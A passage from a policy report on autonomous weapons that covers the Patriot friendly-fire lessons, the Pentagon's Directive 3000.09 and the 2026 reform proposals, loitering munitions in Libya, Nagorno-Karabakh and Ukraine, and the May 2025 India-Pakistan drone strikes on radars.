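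British recommendations focused on the Tornado's transponder and on airspace. The head of RAF Strike Command wanted every aircraft to complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and cockpit warnings to cover every kind of transponder failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. These measures addressed the fault that had made the Tornado look hostile, but they would not have saved the F/A-18 if that shootdown began with a false track.

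The Defense Science Board saw IFF as a much wider problem. Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve and money to fix it. The board called for safe corridors for returning aircraft, better sharing of data between air defence systems, and more control for Patriot operators, with new software, displays and training to support it.

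The Army made some of these changes. Its *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radios that connected battalion command posts to higher headquarters, and software that identified and classified objects better. Instructors began to train soldiers on incidents like those of 2003 and to teach them how to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted that the system could be wrong.

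A 2006 test of new software was less encouraging. The Army had added a coordination centre at battalion level, similar to the room from which an Aegis cruiser fights, because it no longer thought that two people in a van were enough. Hawley, whose team helped to evaluate the test, reports that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The Army's evaluators concluded that operators needed more training to use the new version than the current standard provided. Those who requested the software's release to units mostly ignored these problems.

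Progress after that was slow. In a letter to the Armed Forces Journal's *Controlling armed robots* (2011), Hawley wrote that the Army was backing away from fully automatic operation, "albeit slowly". In 2017 he found that training courses were not much longer, that soldiers still changed jobs too soon, and that errors like those of 2003 still occurred when a test did not follow its script.

The Army also changed the rules for each type of target. According to an Army manual quoted in the Brookings article, crews may now engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. For ballistic and anti-radiation missiles they can choose either mode, but they typically use the automatic one. The change appears to be a direct response to 2003, but it protects only aircraft that the computer recognises as aircraft. In 2003 the computer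 classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. If it repeated those mistakes, the missile rule would apply to both jets, and the crew would probably be in automatic mode.

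## The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, 2012–2026

In 2012, nine years after the Patriot accidents, the Pentagon adopted Directive 3000.09, a general policy on weapons that choose their own targets. It requires such weapons to allow for human judgement and to pass realistic tests. Some also need approval from senior officials before development and again before the armed forces field them. A drone like the Harpy would need that approval, but a Patriot battery defending a base in automatic mode would not.

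### How the directive has changed

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Scharre had led the group that drafted it. The original text (Department of Defense, 2012) already required both rounds of approval. A 2017 amendment only updated job titles and references.

In January 2023 the Pentagon replaced the directive with a longer version. The new version added the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, a flowchart for deciding which weapons need senior approval, and a working group to support the officials who give that approval. Horowitz, who led the revision, called it "not a major policy change", Breaking Defense (2023) reported.

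The Pentagon made no further revision in 2025. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the memorandum requires the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, and the 2023 version is the latest known text.

### What counts as human judgement

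The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons by what the operator decides. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and rank possible targets and time the shot. An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is designed so that an operator can stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

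The directive requires all these weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". But senior reviewers must consider how people would exercise judgement in planning as well as in use, so human judgement need not come at the moment of attack.

The review process exists partly so that officials can approve weapons that attack without a human in the loop, but Pentagon officials still describe the policy as stricter than that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes one who said in June 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop".

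### A HARM, a Harpy and a Patriot battery

| Weapon and use | Category | Senior review | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile fired at a chosen radar | Semi-autonomous | No | An operator has selected the target |
| Harpy with no operator after launch | Autonomous, unsupervised | Yes | People have selected only an area and a target class |
| Patriot in automatic mode, defending a base | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No | An exemption covers local defence against sudden or massed attacks |

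The HARM steers itself, but the directive treats "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous if crews' tactics and procedures maximise the probability that, when the seeker switches on, its "acquisition basket" contains only targets an operator selected. The basket is the space in which the seeker can detect a target. Crews can keep other radars out of it by locating the target accurately, timing the shot, and holding fire when similar radars are nearby.

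The size of the basket makes a large difference. Suppose that radars which the seeker could confuse with its target are scattered at random, with an average of one per 10,000 square kilometres. If the seeker can detect radars over an area of A square kilometres, the chance that at least one wrong radar is in view is:

1 − e^(−A/10,000)

At an illustrative density, the chance is 0.8% for a circle with a radius of 5 kilometres and 54% for one with a radius of 50 kilometres. The directive does not set a maximum for this risk, so the services have to decide how good their procedures need to be.

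A pilot who fires a HARM only in the general direction of a threat has not selected a target. Under the directive, commanders need specific approval to use an autonomous weapon outside the exempt categories, so a shot like that might break the rules even with an ordinary missile. Outsiders who inspect a missile can't easily tell how carefully crews will aim it in a war.

A Harpy clearly counts as autonomous rather than semi-autonomous under the directive. A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class of target or "a particular model of tank or aircraft". By the same reasoning, an operator who sends a Harpy to search an area for a certain model of radar has not selected a specific target group. None of the exemptions applies either, because nobody supervises the drone and it is built to attack rather than to defend.

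If the Pentagon developed a drone of this kind, the drone would need two approvals. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would all have to approve it before formal development. The same officials would have to approve it again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment would replace the one for research and engineering. A Harpy bought ready-made from Israel would presumably need only the second approval.

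The reviewers would have to verify that the drone could finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended and, if it could not, would break off or ask an operator for further input. A Harpy without a data link cannot ask an operator, but it could meet the requirement by destroying itself when its time ran out, so the directive does not necessarily require a link. The reviewers would also have to check that the design and planned use took account of "risks to non-targets". They could reasonably ask about airport radars and crowded search areas, although they could not establish in advance where an enemy battery would be during an attack.

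A Harpy with AI might have to meet a stricter requirement. The Pentagon's AI principles call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Simple matching of radar signals probably does not count as AI, but a trained image classifier would. A drone that relied on such a classifier would probably not satisfy this principle if nobody could contact it after launch.

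Approval for use against radars would not automatically extend to other targets. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Adding one more enemy radar to the target library probably would not require a new review, but adding a camera and software for attacking vehicles that emit no radar signals almost certainly would.

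### Why Patriot is exempt

The exemption for Patriot covers operator-supervised weapons that defend installations with people in them, or crewed platforms such as ships, against "time-critical or saturation attacks". These weapons may select only "materiel targets", meaning equipment rather than people, though crewed aircraft presumably count as equipment. Similar exemptions cover weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, and weapons such as jammers that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

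It is reasonable to treat defensive weapons differently, because they usually protect a known place, an operator can stop them, and a salvo of ballistic missiles may leave no time to approve each shot. But the accidents of 1988 and 2003 all involved supervised air defences. Aegis as the Vincennes used it, with a person authorising the launch, would not need senior review either. The Pentagon's most demanding check would therefore not have applied to the weapons involved in the best-documented fatal mistakes. This does not prove that supervised weapons are more dangerous than unsupervised ones, which armed forces have used far less.

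Whether a weapon counts as operator-supervised also depends on how it is designed, whether or not the operator can make good use of the ability to stop it. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and little information besides the computer's classification.

Exempt weapons still have to meet the directive's general rules, some of which address what went wrong in Iraq. Displays must make clear what the operator has to do and what the system will do by itself. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18, the officer in charge misunderstood this division of tasks. The services must also certify that operators have had suitable training, and must review that training periodically. But similar promises had failed before, since "positive human control" of Patriot was already required in 2003.

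### What testing can show

The directive requires tests in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts and uses countermeasures. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and do further testing if the software changes after the main operational tests. The services must also watch for changes in a weapon's surroundings that could make earlier results unreliable, which would have been useful before the Army took Patriot to Iraq.

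The directive requires reducing the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but it does not give a number. Rare errors are hard to detect in any case. Patriot made roughly one fatal error per 20,000 friendly sorties in Iraq. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent trials, testers can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate was below one in 20,000, they would need about 60,000 friendly flights without a mistake.

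No test range can provide that many. Simulations can, and the directive encourages their use in testing software, but their value depends on how well programmers guess what could go wrong. A false track caused by interference between batteries might never appear in a simulation.

### Weapons outside the directive

The directive excludes some weapons, including mines, unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator steers by hand, for instance with a laser or a wire. Excluding mines is somewhat arbitrary. The directive would presumably have excluded CAPTOR, the Navy's deep-water mine, even though it chose its own targets. Yet a Harpy, which some analysts compare to an airborne mine, needs two senior approvals.

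The policy also excludes cyber weapons. Horowitz told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies govern them and that the Pentagon saw no need to add them to this one.

### Legal reviews under Article 36

A legal review is separate from the senior review and covers more weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 protocol that also contains the rule of precautions, applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. (The campaign group Article 36 takes its name from this rule.)

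The article binds only states that have joined the protocol. More than 170 have, including Britain, Germany, China, Russia and South Korea. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not joined. Of the five countries known to use the Harpy, only China and South Korea have this duty under the treaty.

The United States reviews weapons as a matter of its own policy. Under the directive, lawyers must examine every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that the services intend to acquire or modify, including weapons that need no senior review, such as the HARM and the Patriot.

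A Harpy would probably pass an Article 36 review, because a weapon with lawful uses is not unlawful in itself, and someone could use a Harpy lawfully in an empty desert where the only radars belonged to the enemy. Lawyers could recommend limits on where and for how long crews may use it, but the commander must still judge whether a particular launch would be proportionate, since lawyers could not decide that years in advance. Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews or show them to any outside body.

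### Whether the directive is a workable safeguard

The directive's main strength is that officials must consider human judgement and testing before they commit to a weapon. Secrecy kept Tacit Rainbow from the usual review board, but the directive has no exception for secret programmes. It also treats a prototype as fielded once the armed forces put it into operational use, so a service cannot avoid review by calling a weapon a demonstration. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision had turned a vague process into a procedure officials could follow.

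Critics point to the directive's waiver, which any of the officials responsible for the reviews may request from the deputy secretary of defence in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver does not remove the separate duties to test the weapon, review its legality and allow for human judgement. But the directive sets no time limit on it and does not require the Pentagon to announce it. Wars create both urgent needs and pressure to field weapons early, so officials are most likely to skip the reviews when they most need an independent opinion.

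The Pentagon also oversees its own compliance with the rules and can rewrite them. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal concerns about autonomous weapons and criticised the lack of transparency. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through senior review. When Human Rights Watch and other groups attended a briefing in January 2023, an official would not comment on individual systems.

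This silence has at least two possible explanations. The services may have built only exempt weapons, perhaps to avoid the review, in which case the directive might have discouraged risky projects. Or officials may have reviewed some weapons in secret, and might have approved risky projects. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, so it is hard to credit the directive with the absence of known accidents. Even the Pentagon's refusal to field LOCAAS is known mainly from Work, a former official.

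Another weakness is that the categories depend on what the Pentagon intends. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function" autonomously. A July 2026 article in Just Security pointed out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A commander who wanted to use their full abilities would need approval, which in a war might be given by waiver, but the weapons would need no further engineering.

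### The reform proposals of 2026

Congress took up the subject in 2026, amid unease about the Trump administration's changes to military AI policy. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, traces the unease partly to January, when Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, ordered AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon then took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

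On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law, so a future Pentagon could not abolish it by itself. The bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". The added wording is linked to Senator Mark Kelly, whose amendment is described in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). According to Liang, weapons would have to allow human supervision, provide a way to intervene or end an attack, include a fail-safe that enables manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets.

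NOTUS objects that the bill still does not explain what human judgement would look like. The objection is partly fair, because the requirements specify which controls engineers must build but not how much an operator must know before using them. The crew of the USS Vincennes had plenty of controls in 1988 when they mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down.

The directive would let senior officials approve a Harpy without a data link. The drone would apparently not meet the bill's requirements as Liang summarises them, because nobody could supervise it or take manual control. Much would depend on the final wording and any exceptions. If lawmakers applied the same requirements to semi-autonomous weapons, they might also rule out ordinary homing missiles that crews cannot recall, which is probably not what they intend.

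The bill would also strengthen testing by requiring the Pentagon's operational test office to ensure that the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, which comes close to independent certification. Under the current directive, the office evaluates only the weapons it oversees. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, and its certification would provide little assurance if it lacked the staff to run proper trials.

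A proposed register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses may be more useful. Hawley had only anecdotal reports of Patriot's near misses in 1991, and a register would have given him figures. It would also make rare errors easier to study statistically, because near misses are more common than shootdowns.

The House version of the bill is less demanding. It tells the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive but leaves more of the details to the department. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's had cleared only the committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). On 22 October the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards.

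*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a different change, expanding the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that assigns targets to drones and other weapons. The present directive already covers part of this. It defines an operator as a person, so a drone that attacks whatever a program selects, with no person choosing the target, is not semi-autonomous.

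Software that only recommends targets is harder to regulate. NOTUS reports that the military's use of AI to identify targets came under scrutiny after American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that outdated data had reportedly labelled as a military facility. NOTUS does not establish that AI chose the school. But if a person approves a target that software proposed from outdated data, the weapon that strikes it still counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, even if that person had no practical way to check the data.

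## Loitering munitions in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine

Loitering munitions began as weapons against radars, but most of the newer ones attack vehicles, buildings or people. Their operators usually pick each target from video, which gives them more control over the attack than a Harpy's crew has. That control matters because recognising a lawful target in a picture is much harder than matching a radar signal. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link to drones, which gives both armies a reason to automate more of the attack. Reports that a Turkish drone attacked people by itself in Libya in 2020 remain unproven.

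### From radars to people

The 2023 study by Bode and Watts covers 24 loitering munitions developed by companies in ten states and acquired by at least 16 states. Its accompanying catalogue sorts them by main target.

| Main target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Radars | 3 | Harpy, Harop, Chien Hsiang |
| Tanks and other armoured vehicles | 8 | Lancet-3 (Russia), SkyStriker (Israel), Switchblade 600 (United States) |
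| People and unarmoured vehicles | 13 | Kargu-2 (Turkey), Orbiter 1K (Israel), Switchblade 300 (United States) |

The categories overlap because many of the weapons can carry different warheads and the Harop also attacks tanks. In an ICRC blog post summarizing their findings, Bode and Watts count 14 munitions designed to attack people and 18 that manufacturers advertise for use in populated areas.

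The shift began in the early 2010s, after the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan created demand for weapons that infantry could carry. A Harpy weighs more than 100 kilograms and needs a truck, while many newer munitions weigh about 10 kilograms. Foot soldiers want to hit targets such as a mortar team behind a wall much more often than they need to destroy a radar.

Bode and Watts chose their 24 weapons to cover the leading Israeli and American products, products from newer producers such as Turkey and Poland, and weapons that had seen combat. They also included a few that never entered service. The figures therefore show the kinds of weapons that companies have developed, but not how many of each kind armies own.

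The study relies entirely on open sources, mainly brochures, official statements, press reports, other catalogues and social media posts. Watts and Bode acknowledge that they never observed the weapons in tests or in use. They also could not see the crews' operating rules, so they can report what a weapon may be able to do but not what soldiers let it do. Where possible, they started with material from manufacturers and defence ministries. This is sensible for a drone's weight or range, but manufacturers may exaggerate its autonomy to buyers and play it down when the United Nations takes an interest.

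With those cautions, the study found that all 24 munitions could do at least some of their own navigation, and at least eight apparently had software to recognise targets. Manufacturers still advertised most of them as having a human in the loop. Horowitz, quoted by Bode and Watts, thinks "autonomy" in the advertising often means only that the drone corrects its own flight towards a target a person has identified.

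### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a seven-kilogram quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM. It can fly for about 30 minutes and has a range of ten kilometres. Turkey supplied it to the Government of National Accord (GNA), which was fighting the forces of General Khalifa Haftar for control of western Libya.

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, reported that Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" during a GNA offensive by armed drones or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and other loitering munitions. It said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. News outlets around the world reported this as the first time a machine had hunted people on its own.

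The panel's text does not establish that. The word "or" leaves open which weapon made any particular attack, and the armed drones on the list had remote pilots. The sentence about data connectivity describes how the weapons were programmed, without reporting a specific strike in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target. A munition can also attack without a data link by flying to coordinates that a person has entered, which STM advertised as a feature of the Kargu-2 in 2018. (The panel's phrase "fire, forget and find" does suggest that it had searching in mind.)

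The panel also did not write that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. Bode and Watts think it implied this, partly because it mentioned "significant casualties", but the casualties in the panel's paragraph are Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems.

Even the date is uncertain. The ICRC teaching case *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces a commentary that places the offensive in March 2020. The GNA's prime minister announced it on 27 March, but the panel identified the Kargu-2 on 27 May, according to its list of embargo violations. The drone may have arrived well before the panel learned of it.

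The best evidence that the Kargu-2 could have attacked by itself comes from STM's marketing. Before the panel's report, the company advertised "both autonomous and manual modes", and a promotional video showed the drone detecting a parked pick-up truck and striking it. Afterwards, STM described precision strikes as carried out entirely by the operator. Its chief executive, Hakan Güleryüz, said the drone could not select a target and attack "unless an operator pushes the button". Bode and Watts suspect that the company changed its description of the drone but not the technology. That seems likely, but it means STM had a commercial motive for both descriptions, and neither is good evidence of what happened in Libya.

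The panel's list also includes a Harpy, which the panel identified on 6 April 2020 among the equipment transferred to the GNA's side. Turkey, the GNA's main backer, owns Harpys, and Haftar's Pantsirs used radar. The entry may be evidence that the Harpy has been used in combat, which its public record does not otherwise show, but it records only a transfer.

Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that whether the drone could have operated lawfully matters more than whether it was the first autonomous weapon to kill someone. Retreating soldiers are lawful targets, but soldiers who are surrendering, or too badly wounded to defend themselves, are not. Software might recognise that a soldier has thrown away his rifle, but it might not recognise that another is unconscious or too injured to let go of his. Nasu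 thinks knowingly using a weapon that cannot spare such people may amount to an order to give no quarter, which is a crime.

Nasu thinks a commander could comply with the law without a human judging each strike, by sending the drone only where no civilians are likely to be. The same kind of limit makes a Harpy fairly safe in an empty desert. But it protects only civilians, not a wounded soldier inside the search area.

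### Why a picture is less certain than a radar signal

A radar-hunting drone compares a few properties of a signal, such as its frequency and the timing of its pulses, with a library of known radar signals. The radar's designers and crew determine those properties, which are much the same from every direction and in any weather. A vehicle's appearance, however, changes with the angle, distance, light and season, and its crew can cover it with nets or mud. No programmer can write down every way a tank might appear, so developers train a classifier on example pictures. It is hard to predict how the classifier will treat a picture unlike its examples. Bode and Watts consider this unpredictability most dangerous in towns, where a drone is likely to encounter things it was not trained or tested on.

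Better software would reduce these errors but would leave a legal problem. Suppose a classifier recognises pick-up trucks perfectly, and one in ten pick-ups on a road carries fighters. A drone programmed to attack pick-ups would still hit a civilian one nine times out of ten. Military radars rarely raise this problem because they are military objectives by nature, whereas a pick-up becomes one only when used for military purposes.

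People are even harder to identify as targets. Uniforms help in a war between regular armies, but many fighters in civil wars wear ordinary clothes. Nasu gives the example of farmers who carry rifles to defend their land. A drone that relied on detecting weapons would correctly find the rifle but still attack a civilian.

Radar matching can also fail, as it did in 2003 when an American pilot's missile hit a friendly Patriot radar. That missile still hit a military radar, whereas an image classifier's error may send the weapon into something with no military function.

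### Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020

Azerbaijan fought Armenian forces over Nagorno-Karabakh for six weeks in the autumn of 2020. Bode and Watts, using SIPRI estimates, list about 50 Harops, 80 Orbiter 1Ks and 100 SkyStrikers in Azerbaijan's stocks. At first, Azerbaijan seems to have used loitering munitions mainly against radars and missile launchers. As the war went on, it turned them on artillery, armour, supply lines and soldiers in assembly areas, probably because fewer Armenian air defences were left to attack. Manufacturers had taken three decades to broaden the weapons' targets in the same way.

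Azerbaijan used decoys in its attacks on air defences, as Israel had in 1982. It reportedly converted Soviet-era An-2 biplanes to fly by remote control and sent them towards Armenian missile batteries. When the batteries' radars tracked the biplanes, Harops attacked the radars. A video from October appears to show a Harop destroying a radar from an S-300 long-range air defence system.

Sources disagree about whether the Harop can home in on a radar by itself, so the operator's role in these attacks is unclear. If an operator picked the target from video, as IAI describes, the biplanes only showed the operator where to look.

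The makers of the other two munitions also describe an operator in the loop. An official of Elbit, which makes the SkyStriker, said choosing a target was "really just dragging an icon on the screen", and the company says the operator can abort until two seconds before impact. But early press coverage of the Orbiter 1K described a drone that could scan an area, find a target and destroy it on its own.

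None of this shows how Azerbaijani crews used the weapons. Analysts counted destroyed tanks and launchers from videos and photographs, but the images often did not show which munition had hit them. About 4,000 Armenian soldiers died in the war, and nobody outside the Azerbaijani armed forces can say how many died in loitering munition strikes or whether a person selected each target. Fighting also took place in populated areas, but Bode and Watts could not establish whether anyone used loitering munitions there.

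### Ukraine up to early 2023

By January 2023 the two sides in Ukraine had used at least six types of loitering munition, far more often than in the earlier wars. Russia had its own KUB and Lancet-3. Ukraine had the American Switchblade 300 and Phoenix Ghost, the Australian Drone40 and the Polish Warmate.

Russia's KUB can fly to coordinates or search for something that resembles a picture loaded beforehand. Bode and Watts could not tell whether an operator checks the match with the picture. Many articles said the KUB used AI to recognise targets. Bode and Watts traced this claim to a company fact sheet that did not mention the KUB. In March 2022 a KUB came down on a tall building in central Kyiv and set fire to the roof. The Lancet-3's maker says the drone can locate and strike a target autonomously, but it also sends back video and lets an operator inspect the target before the strike.

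Russia also launched large numbers of Iranian-designed Shahed drones. Bode and Watts leave them out of the catalogue because they fly to fixed coordinates that someone has entered and do not loiter. On 17 October 2022, Shaheds hit a block of flats in Kyiv and killed three people. These drones did not select their target, so a rule against autonomous target selection would not have covered them.

Bode and Watts found no proof that either side had let a loitering munition choose its own targets, but Ukrainian officials were considering it. In January 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister for digital transformation, called it "a logical and inevitable next step". Yaroslav Honchar, a lieutenant colonel, said that Ukraine had not done this "yet".

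### How jamming encourages autonomy

The pilot of a small attack drone steers it by watching video sent over a radio link. A jammer drowns out the link with noise on the same frequencies. Troops put jammers near what they want to protect, so the pilot often loses control in the last part of the flight, when accuracy matters most.

Both armies have responded with machine vision. The pilot selects a target on the screen, and the software stores its image and steers towards it even if the target moves. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published in June 2025, dates the growing focus on this technology to mid-2023 and attributes Ukraine's interest largely to jamming. Ukrainian officials have also called machine vision a key response to jamming, according to UNITED24 Media's *New AI-guided drone system helps Ukraine bypass Russian jamming*.

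A rough calculation shows the attraction. Suppose that a pilot gets a drone to within a kilometre of the target on 80% of flights, but that jamming near the target leaves only a quarter of those pilots in control to the end. Then 20% of the drones arrive. If the software can take over at one kilometre and never loses the target, 80% do. (The figures are invented, and real software does lose targets.)

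There is fairly good evidence that such drones work at least sometimes. In The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*, a pilot with the call sign Mex describes hitting what seemed to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away, and says he could not have reached it without the software. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video that Russian forces intercepted from a Ukrainian drone. It shows the drone locking on and continuing after the signal fails. The video is better evidence than the pilot's account because Ukraine did not choose to release it, but neither shows how often the drones miss.

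Ukraine has introduced dozens of these systems and put some of them in thousands of drones, according to *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*. That is a small number compared with the millions of drones The Gaze says each side makes in a year. People in the industry admit that the software often needs improvement and depends on battlefield conditions.

Locking on helps only if the pilot can fly the drone close enough to see the target. If the enemy's jamming reaches farther out, the drone must also navigate there on its own, and an army may then want it to search for a target when it arrives. Locking on, navigating and searching each take different decisions away from people.

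| What the drone does without a link | Who chose the target | What people can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Follows an object that the pilot locked on to | Pilot, during the flight | Call off the attack |
| Finds its way to a fixed place | Planner, before launch | See whether the place has changed |
| Searches for a type of object | Drone | Choose the target or call off the attack |

The first row describes a homing munition. A person has already chosen the target, and at 100 kilometres an hour the last kilometre takes 36 seconds, which leaves little time for the situation to change. The software also has an easier task than classification, since it only has to find the same object from one video frame to the next. It can still follow the wrong vehicle if the target passes behind trees and a similar one comes out, and by then the pilot cannot correct the mistake.

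Some larger Ukrainian drones fit the second row. Trench Art's *When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves* (2026) reports that special forces use medium-range drones that navigate by matching the terrain below them when the link fails.

Long-range drones may be moving towards the third. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) describes onboard computers that take over from manual guidance for the final approach and analyse live video to identify military equipment. If the software only helps the drone hit a target that a planner chose, the drone resembles a cruise missile. If the software can choose any suitable vehicle in the area, people have no more control over the choice than they have with a Harpy, and a vehicle is much harder to recognise than a radar signal.

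Ukraine's stated policy requires a human to decide on every strike. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that fully autonomous warfare remained an aspiration and that human oversight was still critical in decisions to attack.

Armies can also respond to jamming with a better link. From January 2026 Russia intensified its attacks on Ukrainian supply lines, mainly after its developers had begun fitting drones with Starlink satellite terminals on a large scale, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. The terminals let pilots keep control over longer distances. Jamming is therefore a strong motive for autonomy but does not make it inevitable. A satellite link depends on the satellites' operator, so an army that has one may still want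 software as a backup.

### Whether the standard of control has fallen

Bode and Watts argue that loitering munitions have helped make a lower quality of human control seem normal. But they also found that most manufacturers expect an operator to inspect and approve each target, which they describe as a widely accepted principle. If human control is judged by whether an operator approves each target, the standard has risen since the Harpy.

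Their argument is therefore mainly about how meaningful the operator's approval is. The operator of a small munition may be close to the fighting, with a few minutes of flight time and a narrow camera view. The maker of the Warmate says that one person can control ten of them in a coordinated attack. If all ten reached their targets within a minute, the operator would have six seconds for each. The Patriot accidents make it plausible that such operators would accept whatever the software suggested. But Bode and Watts are extrapolating from air defence, and their three case studies contain no confirmed example of an operator approving a wrong target because a loitering munition proposed it, although armed forces would be unlikely to publish one.

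They also argue that longer range and endurance make the use of force less predictable. This is true of a weapon that picks its own target. But when an operator picks the target from video, a range of 40 kilometres offers more targets without making the result harder to foresee. A gunner firing an ordinary artillery shell usually sees less of the target and cannot call the shell back.

The concern about hidden capabilities is more convincing. The head of AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, said that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today". If so, requiring an operator's approval is a policy that an army could drop under pressure.

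The Ukrainian evidence since 2023 partly supports Bode and Watts. Pilots still choose the target, but they have given up the ability to stop some attacks in the last seconds because they would otherwise lose the drone. Bode and Watts want states to prohibit machine learning in the targeting functions of loitering munitions, which could rule out much of this software. An army that loses thousands of drones to jamming is unlikely to agree. It might accept a narrower rule that let software follow a target a person had chosen but not find a new one. Inspectors would have trouble enforcing that rule, since the same camera and processor can do both.

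## India and Pakistan, May 2025: attacks on radars and escalation

India attacked Pakistani air defence radars with Israeli-made drones on 8 and 9 May 2025, during four days of fighting between the two nuclear-armed countries. News reports say the drones included the Harpy as well as the Harop, which would be the best evidence so far that anyone has used the Harpy in war. Attacks on radars can make such a crisis worse because they make a larger attack easier, whether or not the attacker plans one. In this case, however, leaders on both sides seem to have escalated deliberately, and there is no public evidence that a drone attacked an unintended target.

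### The four days

On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist destination in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of backing them, which Pakistan denied. Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir that it linked to terrorism. India said it had not attacked the Pakistani military.

India may have lost several aircraft because of this restraint. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), a detailed early account, finds evidence that Pakistan brought down up to four Indian planes that morning. Indian pilots faced air defences that India had chosen not to attack first. Attacking them might have killed soldiers and made a limited operation look like the start of a wider war.

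The next night, according to India, Pakistan sent drones and missiles against military targets in 15 places. India replied on the morning of 8 May with drone attacks on Pakistani air defences, and launched more the following night. In the early hours of 10 May it fired missiles at Pakistani airbases, while Pakistan fired ballistic missiles at India. The two armies agreed a ceasefire that afternoon. Fewer than 200 people seem to have died, many of them from shelling in Kashmir. Kimball and Liang (2025), in *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, call the fighting the worst direct violence between the two countries since their 1999 war.

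### Agreed facts and rival claims

The table compares the two governments' accounts with the other evidence that the Stimson Center collected.

| Date | India's account | Pakistan's account | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night of 7–8 May | Pakistan attacked 15 places with drones and missiles | It made no such attack | Videos and debris show that Indian air defences fired, but pictures of drone debris from that morning are lacking |
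| Morning of 8 May | Indian forces attacked air defence radars and disabled a system at Lahore | Its forces shot down up to 29 Harops, and one damaged a military site near Lahore | Videos, and debris that fits Harpys, Harops and decoys |
| Night of 8–9 May | Drones attacked four air defence sites and destroyed a radar | Its forces shot down 48 drones | Less than for the previous morning |
| Night of 9–10 May | Missiles and other weapons hit at least 11 sites, three of them radar sites | India attacked its airbases, including Nur Khan near the capital | Satellite images confirm damage at most of the airbases, but not at the three radar sites |

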